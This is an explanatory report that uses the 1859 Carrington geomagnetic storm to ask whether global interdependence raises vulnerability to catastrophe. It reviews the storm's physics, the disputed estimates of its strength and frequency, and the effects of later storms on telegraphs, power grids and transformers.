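# Globalisation and vulnerability to catastrophe: the Carrington solar storm of 1859 as the test case

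## How a solar storm becomes a disaster, and where interdependence comes in

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that lasts hours to days. The best-known one struck in September 1859 and is named after Richard Carrington, an English astronomer who saw a bright flare on the Sun the day before. The Carrington Event disrupted telegraphs around the world and little else, because the telegraph was almost the only electrical system in wide use. A storm of the same size today would hit power grids, satellites and supply chains that depend on one another across borders.

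That contrast makes the storm a useful test case for a wider dispute about globalisation. Trade and shared infrastructure let a stricken region draw on help from elsewhere, but they also give a local failure more ways to spread. The UK Department for Transport's *Severe space weather* (2025) treats a repeat of 1859 as the realistic worst case for planning. A storm could exceed that benchmark. Schrijver (2015) argues in *Socio-economic hazards and impacts of space weather* that storms form a continuum from small, frequent ones to rare, violent ones.

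### What the Sun sends

A large solar eruption can send three things towards the Earth, at different speeds and with different effects.

The first part of a solar storm to reach Earth is the solar flare, a burst of radiation that includes X-rays. It travels at the speed of light and arrives in about eight minutes, so its effects have begun by the time instruments can detect it. The X-rays alter the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that conducts electricity. According to the US National Weather Service, the ionosphere then promptly loses its ability to reflect long-range radio waves. Aircraft, ships and emergency services that rely on high-frequency radio can lose contact for minutes to a few hours, though only on the daylit side of the planet.

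Energetic particles, mostly protons, come next. The fastest travel at about a third of the speed of light and can reach the Earth in 30 minutes, according to the US Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Radiation Storm*; others take several hours or more. The particles penetrate satellite electronics and can cause them to fail. The Earth's magnetic field guides many of the particles towards the poles, where they block radio signals and raise the radiation dose for people on high-altitude flights.

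The slowest part of a solar storm to reach Earth, the coronal mass ejection (CME), does the most harm. A CME is a cloud of magnetised plasma, or electrically charged gas, and takes between 15 and 96 hours to arrive, according to the Space Weather Prediction Center's *Space Weather 101*. The one in 1859 took 17.6 hours. CMEs cause the largest geomagnetic storms, which can push currents into power grids, change the drag on low-orbiting satellites and degrade the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS. Losing GNSS affects more than navigation, because railways and other networks also take their clock time from it.

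One eruption can produce all three, and eruptions can come in clusters, with effects on the Earth that could last for over a week, according to the Department for Transport. Radio, satellite services and electric power can therefore all be disrupted during the same few days.

### From a cloud of plasma to a current in a power line

Many CMEs that reach the Earth do little. A CME's effect depends largely on which way its magnetic field points. *Geomagnetic Disturbance*, a hazard profile from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, explains that if the field points south, against the Earth's, energy passes efficiently from the solar wind into the magnetosphere, the region of space that the Earth's field dominates. Forecasters cannot measure the field's direction until the CME passes a detector about a million miles from the Earth, which leaves 15 to 45 minutes of firm warning.

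The incoming energy strengthens electric currents high above the ground. Some circle the Earth roughly above the equator, and others flow through the ionosphere, most strongly in the auroral zones around the poles. Every electric current produces a magnetic field, so the field at the Earth's surface changes as these currents grow and shift.

A changing magnetic field induces an electric field in any conductor. Rock conducts, though often badly, and the strength of the induced field depends on the rock as well as on the storm. For the simplest case, uniform ground under a broad disturbance, *Revisiting magnetotelluric theory* (2026) derives the ratio between the electric field E and the magnetic field H at the surface. Its magnitude is

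|E/H| = √(ωμρ)

where μ is a magnetic constant, ρ is the resistivity of the rock, and ω is 2π divided by the period of the disturbance. For the same magnetic disturbance, rock a hundred times more resistive gives an electric field ten times stronger, and a disturbance four times faster gives one twice as strong.

The electric field at the surface is stronger over more resistive rock because the changing magnetic field reaches deeper there, and the surface electric field is the summed effect of all the change beneath it. A magnetic disturbance with a period of T seconds fades to 37% of its surface strength at a depth of about 503√(ρT) metres, where ρ is the rock's resistivity in ohm-metres. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* (2024), a ten-second variation penetrates about a kilometre into wet sedimentary rock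 and about 100 kilometres into dry igneous or metamorphic rock.

The electric field is measured in volts per kilometre, so the voltage adds up along a power line. Over resistive rock, some storms induce more than 10 volts per kilometre, so a line 100 km long can pick up 1,000 volts. A steady current also needs a closed circuit, which high-voltage networks provide because they are connected to the ground at their transformer substations. The resulting geomagnetically induced current (GIC) enters the line from the ground at one substation and returns to the ground at another. Resistive rock increases this current both by strengthening the electric field and by making the line an easier path than the ground.

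A geomagnetically induced current (GIC) varies over seconds to hours, whereas a grid's own current alternates 50 or 60 times a second. A GIC is therefore close to direct current, which transformers are not designed to carry, and it can disrupt their operation or damage them.

Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, name latitude, ground conductivity and grid configuration as the main influences on the geomagnetically induced current (GIC) at a site. The direction, length and operating voltage of the lines all affect it. The same process induces currents in other long conductors, including pipelines, railway signalling and submarine cables today and the telegraph wires of 1859.

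Good evidence supports this chain of causes. Love, Bedrosian and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards*, mapped the electric fields of the March 1989 storm across the United States and found that power systems had suffered interference where and when those fields were intense. Predicting the field at a particular spot is much harder because the ground is not made of uniform layers. *Revisiting magnetotelluric theory* calculated the electric fields of the May 2024 storm at 1,614 American survey sites. The fields from layered models differed from those based on the ground's measured response by a median of 46%, counting both strength and direction. Any estimate of the voltage on a particular line has an error of about that size unless someone has surveyed the ground beneath it.

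### Two ways to measure a storm

Scientists usually rank storms by Dst, an hourly index in nanotesla (nT) from four low-latitude observatories. It measures the part of the magnetic disturbance that is roughly uniform around the planet. *Principles Of Heliophysics* (2019) describes this as the part that a ring of current near the equatorial plane would produce. A more negative Dst means the storm has weakened Earth's magnetic field more.

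Power engineers care more about dB/dt, the rate at which the magnetic field B changes at one place, often measured in nanotesla per minute. This rate drives a GIC, as explained above. The two measures can differ because a field can fall far but slowly, or fluctuate quickly without falling far. The ring current builds over hours, while auroral currents can surge within minutes.

Measurements from a Finnish gas pipeline in 2003 show that geomagnetically induced current (GIC) can peak well before a storm is strong by the Dst index, and can be weaker when Dst is at its most extreme. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pipeline's largest GIC of that solar cycle, 57.0 amperes, came on 29 October, when Dst had barely reached the level of an intense storm. On 20 November Dst fell to −422 nT, its lowest value of the cycle, but the GIC peaked at only 23.8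 amperes.

Even a good Dst estimate for 1859 does not translate directly into amperes in a modern transformer, but it is still informative because the two tend to rise together in extreme storms. Cliver and colleagues found that the greatest storms on record, including the one in 1859, brought auroral currents and the rapid field changes that accompany them to unusually low latitudes. Simulations reviewed by Wilkerson and colleagues also show strong electric fields reaching the southern United States and central and southern Europe, where auroral currents normally pose little risk to power grids.

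### Why the same storm can do more harm

A solar storm becomes a disaster only when it affects something people need. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines risk as potential loss, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The USGS uses "hazard" to mean the probability that a dangerous natural event of a certain size will occur in a given place and period. PreventionWeb (2015), a UN source on disaster risk, uses "exposure" to mean the people and assets where the hazard can strike, and "vulnerability" to mean their susceptibility to damage and loss.

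For a strong electric field over New England, the hazard is the chance that it occurs. The exposure is the transformers and lines underneath it, and the households they serve. Vulnerability is how readily the transformers fail, and how much else stops when they do. Capacity is whatever limits the loss, including forecasts, spare parts, trained crews, and neighbouring regions with power to sell. Without exposure, even a violent storm causes no loss. A Carrington-scale storm in 1759 would have produced only auroras and some erratic compass readings.

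People alter floods and wildfires through urbanisation and climate change, which makes it hard to tell how much of a rising loss comes from nature and how much from society. Solar storms avoid this problem because, as the Department for Transport notes, no human factor affects when space weather occurs or how large it is. A storm identical to that of 1859 could occur today, and any difference in the loss would have to come from changes in what it struck.

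The population and technology exposed to solar storms have grown quickly. Schrijver reports that in the 15 years before 2012, world population rose by 20%, electricity use by 60% and the satellite industry's revenue by 420%, while high-voltage grids became larger and more interconnected. Those figures are now old, but the trend has continued. The storms of October 2003 disrupted 47 satellites, one of which was a total loss. The Department for Transport thinks a similar event now could disrupt hundreds.

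Counts like these measure exposure and do not predict losses. Twice as many satellites would not necessarily mean twice the damage if the newer ones tolerate storms better, and a grid operator with a warning and a rehearsed plan is less vulnerable than one without. Exposure has clearly risen since 1859, but other evidence is needed to tell whether vulnerability per transformer, or per person, has risen too.

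Connections between systems can increase their exposure to a solar storm, but can also help them recover. *Down to Earth with an Electric Hazard from Space*, a conference abstract, describes a power system's vulnerability as dependent on its "topology, interconnection, and grounding", and treats the electric field in the ground separately. A new transmission line between two regions adds another long conductor for a storm to act on, but it also allows one region to send power to the other afterwards.

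### Kinds of connection and kinds of failure

Globalisation is the growth of trade, finance, travel and communication across borders, to the point where production in one country relies on inputs from many others. For example, a phone may be assembled in one country from chips made in a second, using machines built in a third.

Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other's output to work. A gas-fired power station needs gas, and the pipeline that supplies it may need electricity to run its compressors. Both could be in the same city, so interdependence does not require globalisation. Globalisation extends such relations across borders, often beyond the oversight of any single government.

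Systems are tightly coupled when a change in one affects the next almost at once, with no stock or slack in between. An electricity grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The grain trade is much looser, because a country with full silos has months to find another seller if a harvest fails.

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each causes the next. In the Department for Transport's example, a power cut halts electric trains and disrupts communications, which makes it harder to help the stranded passengers. Tight coupling speeds up a cascade and leaves operators less time to stop it.

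In a common-cause failure, by contrast, a single event makes several components fail together, and the backups may be among them. According to UNDRR, the 1989 storm that blacked out Québec also affected backup equipment, and restoring power became harder.

A solar storm can set off a cascade of failures and also disable many systems directly at the same time. Stocks, spare capacity and circuit breakers can stop a cascade, but they help against the direct damage only if the storm has spared them, so distance matters a good deal. A neighbouring grid at the same latitude, on the same resistive rock, may be in trouble when its help is needed. A transformer supplier nearer the equator, or on more conductive ground, is more likely to be still operating. Long-distance trade could therefore cause problems during a storm, but it could also be the best protection against one.

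Testing whether interdependence raises the loss from a storm of a given size means comparing the connected world with a less connected one under the same storm, and weighing the losses that links spread against the help they bring. Even if interdependence does raise the loss from each great storm, the world could still be much better off with it, provided that it recovered afterwards. The benefits accrue every year and include the wealth that pays for spare transformers, whereas the Department for Transport puts the return period of a storm like that of 1859 at 100 to 200 years.

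## What the 1859 storm did, how strong it was and how often one like it comes

The return period of 100 to 200 years is uncertain because it depends on how strong the 1859 storm was, which scientists have reconstructed from a handful of instruments, and on how quickly storms become rarer as they become stronger. The written record of 1859 is more reliable, and it describes what happened to the telegraph, the only large electrical network of the time.

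### Two storms in one week

On 1 September 1859 Carrington was observing the Sun with a telescope when a white light flared up near a group of sunspots. Richard Hodgson, another English observer, saw it too. Readings from magnetic instruments at Greenwich and Kew, near London, jumped by about 110 nT at almost the same time, because the flare's X-rays had strengthened electric currents in the ionosphere. *The 1859 space weather event revisited* (Cliver, 2013) uses the size of that jump to rate the flare at about X45 on the scale of peak X-ray intensity. The strongest flare of the space age, in November 2003, was about X35.

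The CME that followed reached the Earth in about 17 hours. *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love and colleagues, 2024) gives 17.6 hours. *Temporal Variations of the Three Geomagnetic Field Components at Colaba Observatory* (Hayakawa, Nevanlinna and colleagues, 2021) gives 17.1 hours or less, based on a re-reading of the records of an observatory in Bombay. Either way, the cloud averaged about 2,400 kilometres per second.

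The Carrington storm was the second great storm in a week. Another had begun on 28 August, and many of the best-known stories about the Carrington Event come from that earlier night. Elias Loomis, a professor who collected reports of the auroras, was in Lewiston, Maine. *Compendium of the eight articles on the "Carrington Event"* (Shea and Smart, 2006) reprints his account of a light so bright that he could read the finest newspaper type at about ten in the evening. Over the following days people saw auroras from Canada to Cuba and Jamaica, and from California to central Europe. During the September storm the aurora was directly overhead at magnetic latitudes as low as 25 degrees, according to Love and colleagues. Magnetic latitude runs from 0 degrees at the magnetic equator to 90 at the magnetic poles, and auroras normally stay in a ring around each pole.

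George Prescott, an American telegraph engineer, gives the fullest account of the storm's effects on the telegraph in *History, Theory and Practice of the Electric Telegraph* (1860). He reports that on 28 August the lines were useless for business throughout the northern United States and Canada. Even circuits only twelve miles long were hard to work. Between Québec and Father's Point, skilled operators took five hours to send about 400 words of a press report, then gave up and closed the line for the night. In Washington, a shock stunned an operator named Frederick Royce when his forehead brushed a ground wire. At Pittsburgh, the coils of the instruments grew too hot to touch.

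The current behaved as the theory of geomagnetically induced currents predicts. It came in waves that usually lasted about fifteen seconds, each in the opposite direction to the one before. Waves running with the battery current made the electromagnets pull harder than their springs could overcome, so they stuck, while waves running against it cancelled the battery current and the electromagnets lost their pull.

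On the morning of 2 September, currents from the storm made the lines out of Boston unworkable from eight o'clock, when business began, until half past. The Boston and Portland operators then disconnected their batteries and joined the wire to the ground at each end. The storm current could now move the magnet whichever way it flowed, because there was no battery current for it to add to or cancel. The Portland operator found the signal "much better than when the batteries were on", and the two men worked the line this way for more than two hours. Operators between South Braintree and Fall River, about 40 miles apart, did the same for more than an hour. Messages could pass only in the short intervals when the current was neither too strong nor too weak, and Prescott thought the line still worked less well than with batteries on a normal day.

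Cliver found very little burning in the original reports of the 1859 storm: scorched wood and paint at Springfield, Massachusetts, some paper set alight in Norway, and a fire in the woodwork of a switchboard in Baltimore. The Springfield damage may not be from the September storm, since the report of it in Prescott's book appears to describe the night of 28 August. Fires during the storm of May 1921 did far more damage. Popular accounts still often say that telegraph wires caught fire in 1859, and Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026) repeats the claim.

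Service returned quickly. In Philadelphia every wire was working normally by nine in the morning on 2 September, and Boston went back to its batteries around eleven. Gizmodo's *How the Carrington Event Let Telegraphs Run on Aurora* reports that most lines were running again the next day and that only a few machines needed repair.

Daily life went on partly because the telegraph failure was brief and partly because little else depended on electricity. Lamps burned gas or oil, trains ran on steam, and a message that could not go by wire could wait or travel by post. The telegraph lines were also loosely coupled, since each had its own batteries and an operator could isolate it by hand without disrupting the next one.

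Judging from where the aurora was overhead, Love and colleagues (2024) think that disruptive electric fields reached every telegraph network in Europe, most of those in North America, Asia and Australia, and many in Africa and South America. Most of the world's electrical infrastructure was exposed to the storm at once, but the loss was small because little else depended on that infrastructure. The damage in 1859 is therefore a poor guide to the damage a similar storm would do now, and the useful evidence from that year concerns the storm's strength.

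### Why estimates of its strength differ by a factor of two

Published values of Dst for the 1859 storm run from about −850 to −1,760 nT. The storm of March 1989 reached about −590 nT, so these values would make the 1859 storm roughly one and a half to three times as strong. At the top of that range, it would be far stronger than any other storm on record.

Most of the disagreement concerns one reading, from the Colaba observatory in Bombay. The automatic recorders at Kew and Greenwich went off scale, but the staff at Colaba read their instruments by eye and wrote down the numbers, so their record has no such upper limit. Bombay is also near the magnetic equator, where the field responds mainly to the ring current that Dst is meant to measure.

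Turning those readings into a Dst value takes several steps. The modern index is an average over N observatories, normally four:

Dst = (1/N) × Σ (H − S − b) / cos φ

For each observatory, H is the hourly average strength of the horizontal magnetic field, S is its ordinary daily variation, b is its quiet-day level, and φ is the observatory's magnetic latitude. The 1859 record is inadequate for nearly every term. There was one suitable observatory instead of four, its readings were instantaneous rather than hourly averages, and the quiet level was hard to establish because the field had not fully recovered from the August storm.

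Tsurutani and colleagues published the figure of −1,760 nT in 2003. They inferred it from the CME's travel time, using relationships found in other storms, and it seemed to fit a momentary reading of about −1,600 nT at Colaba. Other researchers objected that Dst is an hourly average. Cliver recounts that Siscoe and colleagues averaged the Colaba readings over an hour in 2006 and obtained −850 nT, and that Gonzalez and colleagues obtained −1,050 nT in 2011. Cliver settled on −900 nT.

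Hayakawa and colleagues then located the observatory's printed yearbook for 1859, which contains more readings than earlier studies had used. The extreme reading looked odder beside them. The disturbance was −1,691 nT at 06:20 Universal Time, but the separate series of storm readings, which the staff took minutes later, went no lower than −1,263 nT. Hayakawa and colleagues derived hourly averages between −918 and −979 nT.

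Love and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single observatory represents the global disturbance by comparing individual low-latitude stations with the global Dst index in 18 intense storms between 1957 and 2015. For stations near local noon, as Colaba in Bombay was, Dst was typically 0.96 times the local value, with a scatter of about 12%. The worst hour at Colaba averages −1,004 nT, so their best estimate for Dst is −964 nT, with a 68% chance that the true value lies between −855 and −1,087 nT. Without the 06:20 reading, the estimate is −866 nT, with a range from −768 to −977 nT.

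There are good reasons to doubt the Colaba reading. By the same statistical model, only about one in a million storms with a Dst of −964 nT would produce such an extreme value there. The staff may have made an error, since a reading due shortly before it is missing and the yearbook does not explain why. Or currents other than the ring current may have contributed. Cliver favours an auroral current, and notes that the field in Rome, much closer to the auroras, fell by about 3,000 nT at around the same time. The Colaba field also rebounded by about 1,200 nT in 20 minutes, and a ring current can hardly fade that fast. To reproduce the rebound in a model, Li and colleagues had to assume solar wind about 14 times denser than any hourly value on record.

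The best-supported estimate of the 1859 storm's Dst is therefore roughly −870 to −960 nT, and −1,760 nT should no longer be used. If an auroral current disturbed the needle in Bombay, the extreme reading there is a poor measure of the ring current, but it still suggests that the rapid field changes that affect power grids reached the tropics.

By the lower estimate, the storm of May 1921 was comparable in strength to the 1859 storm. Cliver puts the 1921 storm at between −825 and −900 nT, and observers in Samoa saw its aurora from closer to the magnetic equator than anyone had in 1859.

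### From one storm to a probability

The simplest way to estimate how often such storms occur is to count them. If the storms of 1859 and 1921 both qualify, there have been two in the 167 years since 1859, or about one every 80 years. Starting the count with the record storm biases this estimate upward, because the storm itself determined the starting date. Starting the day after it ended would halve the estimated frequency.

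The main alternative is to estimate how often strong storms occur from the many weaker ones in the modern record. Riley (2012), in *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, assumed that storms follow a power law, in which each doubling of a strength threshold reduces the number of storms beyond it by the same factor. If storms beyond −400 nT were a tenth as common as those beyond −200 nT, those beyond −800 nT would be a hundredth as common. By extrapolating to −850 nT, Riley estimated a 12% chance of a Carrington-scale storm in the following decade.

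Riley's estimate of a 12% chance per decade is equivalent to about 1.3% a year (1 − 0.88^(1/10), where 0.88 is the chance of a decade without such a storm). Later estimates under 2% per decade are equivalent to less than about 0.2% a year. One of these, by Moriña and colleagues in 2019, ranged from 0.46% to 1.88% per decade. The difference matters for anything built to last decades. Over 40 years, Riley's rate implies a 40% chance of at least one such storm, while a rate of 2% per decade implies 8%.

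David Roodman, an economist who studied the problem for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, criticised Riley's extrapolation in *The Risk of Geomagnetic Storms to the Grid* (2015). Moderate storms far outnumber great ones, so they largely determine the slope of Riley's line. The strongest storms in the data are rarer than the line predicts, which suggests that the true curve bends downwards. Roodman preferred extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to only the most extreme events and allows it to bend. His central estimate was well below Riley's, with a wide margin of error.

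Riley later showed that the estimate depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the storm record. In *Extreme Geomagnetic Storms* (2017), he and Jeffrey Love put the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 at about 10% per decade using a power law, and about 3% using a lognormal curve, whose tail falls away faster. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped widely.

Roodman's criticism is sound but not conclusive, because the record is too short to rule out Riley's rate. The standard Dst series began in 1957 and contains no Carrington-scale storm, but even at Riley's rate there would be about a 40% chance of that.

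Love and colleagues (2024) used a longer record, fitting an extreme-value curve to storms from 1902 to 2019, including the 1921 storm. The curve gives 0.0107 storms of at least −964 nT per solar cycle of 10.73 years, or one every 1,003 years. For storms of at least −866 nT, it gives one every 445 years. Uncertainty about the strength of the 1859 storm is alone enough to widen the first estimate to a range of 405 to 2,824 years and the second to 200 to 1,118 years.

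| Basis of the estimate | Return period | Chance per decade | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, −850 nT or stronger | about 80 years | 12% | 1.3% |
| UK official planning range | 100–200 years | 5–10% | 0.5–1% |
| Extreme-value curve, −866 nT or stronger | 445 years | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Extreme-value curve, −964 nT or stronger | 1,003 years | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Oddly, the last two rows imply that the world is in more danger if the 1859 storm was weaker than people think, as Love and colleagues point out. The storm disrupted the telegraph whatever its Dst was, and if a weaker storm could do that, such disruption should happen more often.

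An estimate of around 0.2% a year has better statistical support than 1.3%, because it does not assume that the rarest storms follow a trend fitted mainly to ordinary ones. But the evidence does not rule out a rate several times higher, and the official range is reasonable for a planner who prefers to err on the side of caution.

### Whether the Sun could do worse

In July 2012 the Sun threw out a CME at about 2,000 kilometres per second. It missed the Earth but swept over STEREO-A, a NASA spacecraft orbiting the Sun, which measured it. Baker and colleagues calculated in *A major solar eruptive event in July 2012* (2013) that a direct hit on the Earth could have produced a Dst as low as −1,182 nT. The eruption became famous as a near miss by a second Carrington Event.

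A newer calculation is much less alarming. In *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026) compared storm strength with the electric field of the solar wind, which depends on the wind's speed and on how strongly its magnetic field points south. For the electric field recorded in 2012, 69.6 millivolts per metre (mV/m), they expect a Dst of about −495 nT, with a range of −378 to −648 nT. That storm would have been severe, but probably weaker than the one in March 1989.

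Tree rings provide much older evidence. Energetic solar particles create radiocarbon when they strike the atmosphere, and trees store it in their annual rings. Bard and colleagues (2023) found a sharp radiocarbon spike in the remains of trees that grew in the French Alps 14,300 years ago. The solar event that caused it was perhaps ten times as large as the one in 1859.

That ratio is very rough, because nobody measured the particles in 1859. Cliver reports that they left no detectable signal in polar ice, and his best estimate of their number could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. More importantly, tree rings record particles, and a large particle storm can occur without a large geomagnetic storm. The eruptions of August 1972 produced the largest particle storm in Cliver's survey of the satellite era and a CME that reached Earth in 14.6 hours, faster than Carrington's, but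 the geomagnetic storm that followed was weaker than the one in March 1989. The ancient spike is therefore good evidence that the Sun can produce particle storms far more dangerous to satellites and aircraft than the one in 1859, but weaker evidence about the danger to power grids.

Other stars offer a larger sample. Vasilyev and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, searched observations of some 56,000 stars that resemble the Sun in temperature and brightness. They found that such a star releases a flare of more than 10³⁴ erg about once a century. Cliver estimates that the Carrington flare radiated about 5 × 10³² erg, so these flares were at least 20 times as energetic.

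The Sun probably does not behave the same way. Two theoretical studies that Cliver reviews estimated that sunspot groups of the sizes observed so far could power flares of at most 10³³ and 6 × 10³³ erg. Both limits are below the energies of the flares that Vasilyev and colleagues counted, so the Sun would need larger spots than anyone has recorded to produce such flares. Tree rings covering thousands of years also contain only a handful of spikes like the one from the Alps, far fewer than one a century. Either most superflares do not send many particles towards the Earth, or the flaring stars differ from the Sun in some way that astronomers have missed.

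### Whether the Earth sets a limit

Vasyliūnas (2011), in *The largest imaginable magnetic storm*, calculated that Dst can fall no lower than about −2,500 nT, however violent the eruption. The Earth's magnetic field holds the particles of the ring current in place against their outward pressure, and it can hold no more once their pressure matches its own.

People have described that limit as about one and a half times the strength of the Carrington storm, which is correct only if the storm reached −1,760 nT. The limit is more than two and a half times the revised figure of −964 nT, so a storm could exceed the 1859 one by much more than the older figures implied. The limit applies to Dst, not to how fast the magnetic field changes, so it does not cap the currents in power lines.

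Many physicists believed that a second limit took effect much earlier. Over the polar regions, magnetic activity rises in proportion to the strength of a moderate solar wind, but it seemed to level off in measurements of very strong wind. Theorists proposed ten explanations for this "saturation". In *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* (2022), Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues argue that the levelling off is a statistical illusion. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026.

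The main spacecraft monitoring the solar wind sit about 1.5 million kilometres upstream of the Earth, and the wind changes before it arrives, so a reading there is only an uncertain estimate of what hits the magnetosphere. According to *A statistical mirage in space weather*, an explainer from the International Space Science Institute, an extreme reading is more often an overestimate of a fairly strong wind than an underestimate of an even stronger one, because extreme winds are rare.

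In the simplest case, where both the true wind and the error follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true value is

m + r × (measured value − m), with r = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average wind, s is the natural spread of the wind and e is the spread of the error. If the error is half as large as the natural spread, r is 0.8, and a reading far above average overstates the excess by a quarter. The Earth responds to the true wind, so plotting its response against the measured wind makes the response look weaker than it is.

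A constant r would change the line's slope but keep it straight. Sivadas and colleagues find that the real error is at least 30%, grows with the strength of the wind, and combines with uncertainty about when the wind will arrive. Strong winds also follow a skewed, lognormal distribution. When they simulated measurements with these properties, a perfectly proportional response appeared to level off in the familiar way. When they corrected the real data for the same errors, the response became a straight line up to 15 mV/m. Extended to 25 mV/m, that line gives about twice the activity researchers had expected.

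The doubling is extrapolated, because the corrected data end at 15 mV/m. The 2012 eruption reached 69.6 mV/m on a closely related measure. Sivadas and colleagues accept that saturation could still occur at strengths nobody has observed.

One of the journal's referees was not persuaded that they had ruled out real saturation at lower strengths either. In the *Peer Review File*, this referee objects that the model's "error" includes changes to the solar wind as it crosses the bow shock, the boundary in front of the Earth where it slows abruptly. Those changes are physical and would occur even if every instrument were perfect, so part of the apparent saturation could be real. Another referee found the analysis convincing and asked for no changes. Sarah Vines, a space scientist who spoke to Physics Today, thought the older explanations may still contain relevant physics.

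Love, Rigler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. In their data, Dst rises more slowly than the solar wind's electric field, and they confidently reject a linear relationship. The two results may be compatible, because theirs concerns the ring current and the other concerns currents over the polar regions. Regression to the mean might also explain some of the curve they found, since they too relied on uncertain solar wind measurements.

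The dispute does not alter the estimates for 1859 or the probabilities based on past values of Dst, because both come from magnetic readings on the ground, which recorded the Earth's response directly. It does affect any scenario that starts with an eruption and calculates the Earth's response, including the calculation for 2012. Scientists use scenarios for one-in-100-year storms to estimate the effects on satellites and power grids, according to *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder*, from the UAF Geophysical Institute, which belongs to the Alaskan university of one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors. If the straight-line relationship holds, scenarios that assume saturation are too mild.

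## What later storms did as dependence on technology grew

Almost every strong storm since 1859 has struck a world with more electrical equipment than the one before, so the storms form a rough natural experiment. If dependence on technology raises the damage, later storms should have done more harm than earlier ones of similar strength. The storms of May 1921, March 1989, October 2003, May 2024 and November 2025 show the change best.

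### Fires, a blackout and slow damage to transformers

The storm of May 1921 was about as strong as the one in 1859. By then people used telephones as well as the telegraph, and railways used electric signals, but most power stations still served a single area over short lines. The worst damage came from fires started by currents in the wires, which burned down a telephone exchange in Karlstad, Sweden, and the railway station in Brewster, New York. Nobody seems to have worked out the total cost.

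By March 1989, when Dst fell to about −590 nT, whole regions relied on long high-voltage lines. Québec was especially exposed because its lines ran from distant northern dams over some of the most resistive rock in the world. *A Canadian perspective on the May 2024 space weather event* (Fiori, 2025) describes the resulting nine-hour blackout of the 21,000-megawatt Hydro-Québec system, which affected six million people.

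The grid failed because its voltage collapsed. A GIC magnetises a transformer's core so strongly that it saturates during part of each cycle. The transformer then draws extra reactive power, which a grid needs to hold its voltage steady, and sends out harmonics, unwanted currents at multiples of the grid's frequency. In Québec the harmonics tripped the devices that supported the voltage, and the whole system went down in about 90 seconds.

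Other Canadian utilities measured strong GICs that night but kept their customers supplied. Québec exchanges power with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not require the grids to be synchronised, and this probably helped stop the collapse from spreading.

Estimates of the cost differ. Wilkerson and colleagues put the damage to the network at about 13.2 million Canadian dollars, citing a study of Hydro-Québec's system. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *A physics-engineering-economic model coupling approach for estimating the socioeconomic impacts*, give up to 6.5 million US dollars for damaged equipment and 13.2 million US dollars for the wider loss to the economy. The repeated 13.2 suggests a single original number whose currency and meaning changed as it was repeated, and the Canadian-dollar version is closer to the source. Either way, the figure is far too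 small to include what six million people lost by going without electricity.

Weaker storms have also caused trouble. Fiori reports that one in July 1982 tripped four transformers and 15 power lines in Sweden and turned railway signals red. In 1991, protective relays, the switches that disconnect equipment when they sense a fault, operated wrongly on six occasions in North America.

The storm at the end of October 2003 reached a Dst of −383 nT. It blacked out part of Malmö in southern Sweden when a relay that was too sensitive to harmonics disconnected a line. About 50,000 customers lost power for up to an hour.

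South Africa had no blackout, but several large transformers deteriorated over the following months and some failed. Engineers had assumed that a country so far from the auroras was safe. Wilkerson and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gaunt and Coetzee whose title includes the phrase "regions incorrectly considered to have low GIC-risk". Such slow damage is easy to miss in a count made the week after a storm, and harder to blame on the storm because transformers also fail with age.

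### How the North American grid came through May 2024

At least five CMEs left the Sun for the Earth on 8 and 9 May 2024. The storm they caused, often called the Gannon storm after the space scientist Jennifer Gannon, lowered Dst to −412 nT. Fiori's maps of North America show an electric field above 1 volt per kilometre somewhere on the continent for almost 24 hours, with brief peaks above 2.5.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid standards, reviewed the storm. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*, a summary by NERC's manager of reliability assessments (Olson, 2026), reports that the grid served every connected customer throughout the three days. Utilities reported five equipment events: voltage-support equipment went out of service in two regions, overvoltage protection went out of service in a third, one generator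 stopped, and operators reduced the output of another.

NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) adds detail from the first reports. Operators at a nuclear plant in the north-eastern United States reduced its output because of high geomagnetically induced current in its main transformer. In western Canada, harmonic filters tripped on a 345-kilovolt line. Harmonics may also have tripped a smaller line and a capacitor bank, and made the voltage oscillate at a solar farm and a battery. Most of the organisations that coordinate the grid reported no effect on operations in their areas.

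PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, began its precautions with a warning on the afternoon of 10 May (PJM, 2024). Nearly nine hours later it declared a "GMD (geomagnetic disturbance) Action", its first since 2014, because geomagnetically induced currents in at least two transformers had been over the limit for ten minutes. PJM then applied stricter limits on how much power could flow between areas, but it never had to reduce a flow to meet them because the lines had spare capacity.

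GIC in transformers' neutral connections, where current passes to or from the ground, exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions. Olson calls these the highest peaks in NERC's database, which begins in 2013. The record is less significant than it sounds because no storm of comparable strength occurred between 2013 and 2024, so the database includes nothing like the storm of October 2003, let alone that of March 1989.

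Wilkerson and colleagues collected 413 sets of geomagnetically induced current (GIC) measurements from across the United States. They discarded 357 that had large gaps or impossible spikes and removed nine duplicates, which left 47 sites. At a typical site the current varied by only a couple of amperes around its average, but the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 amperes at the calmest site to 18 at the most disturbed.

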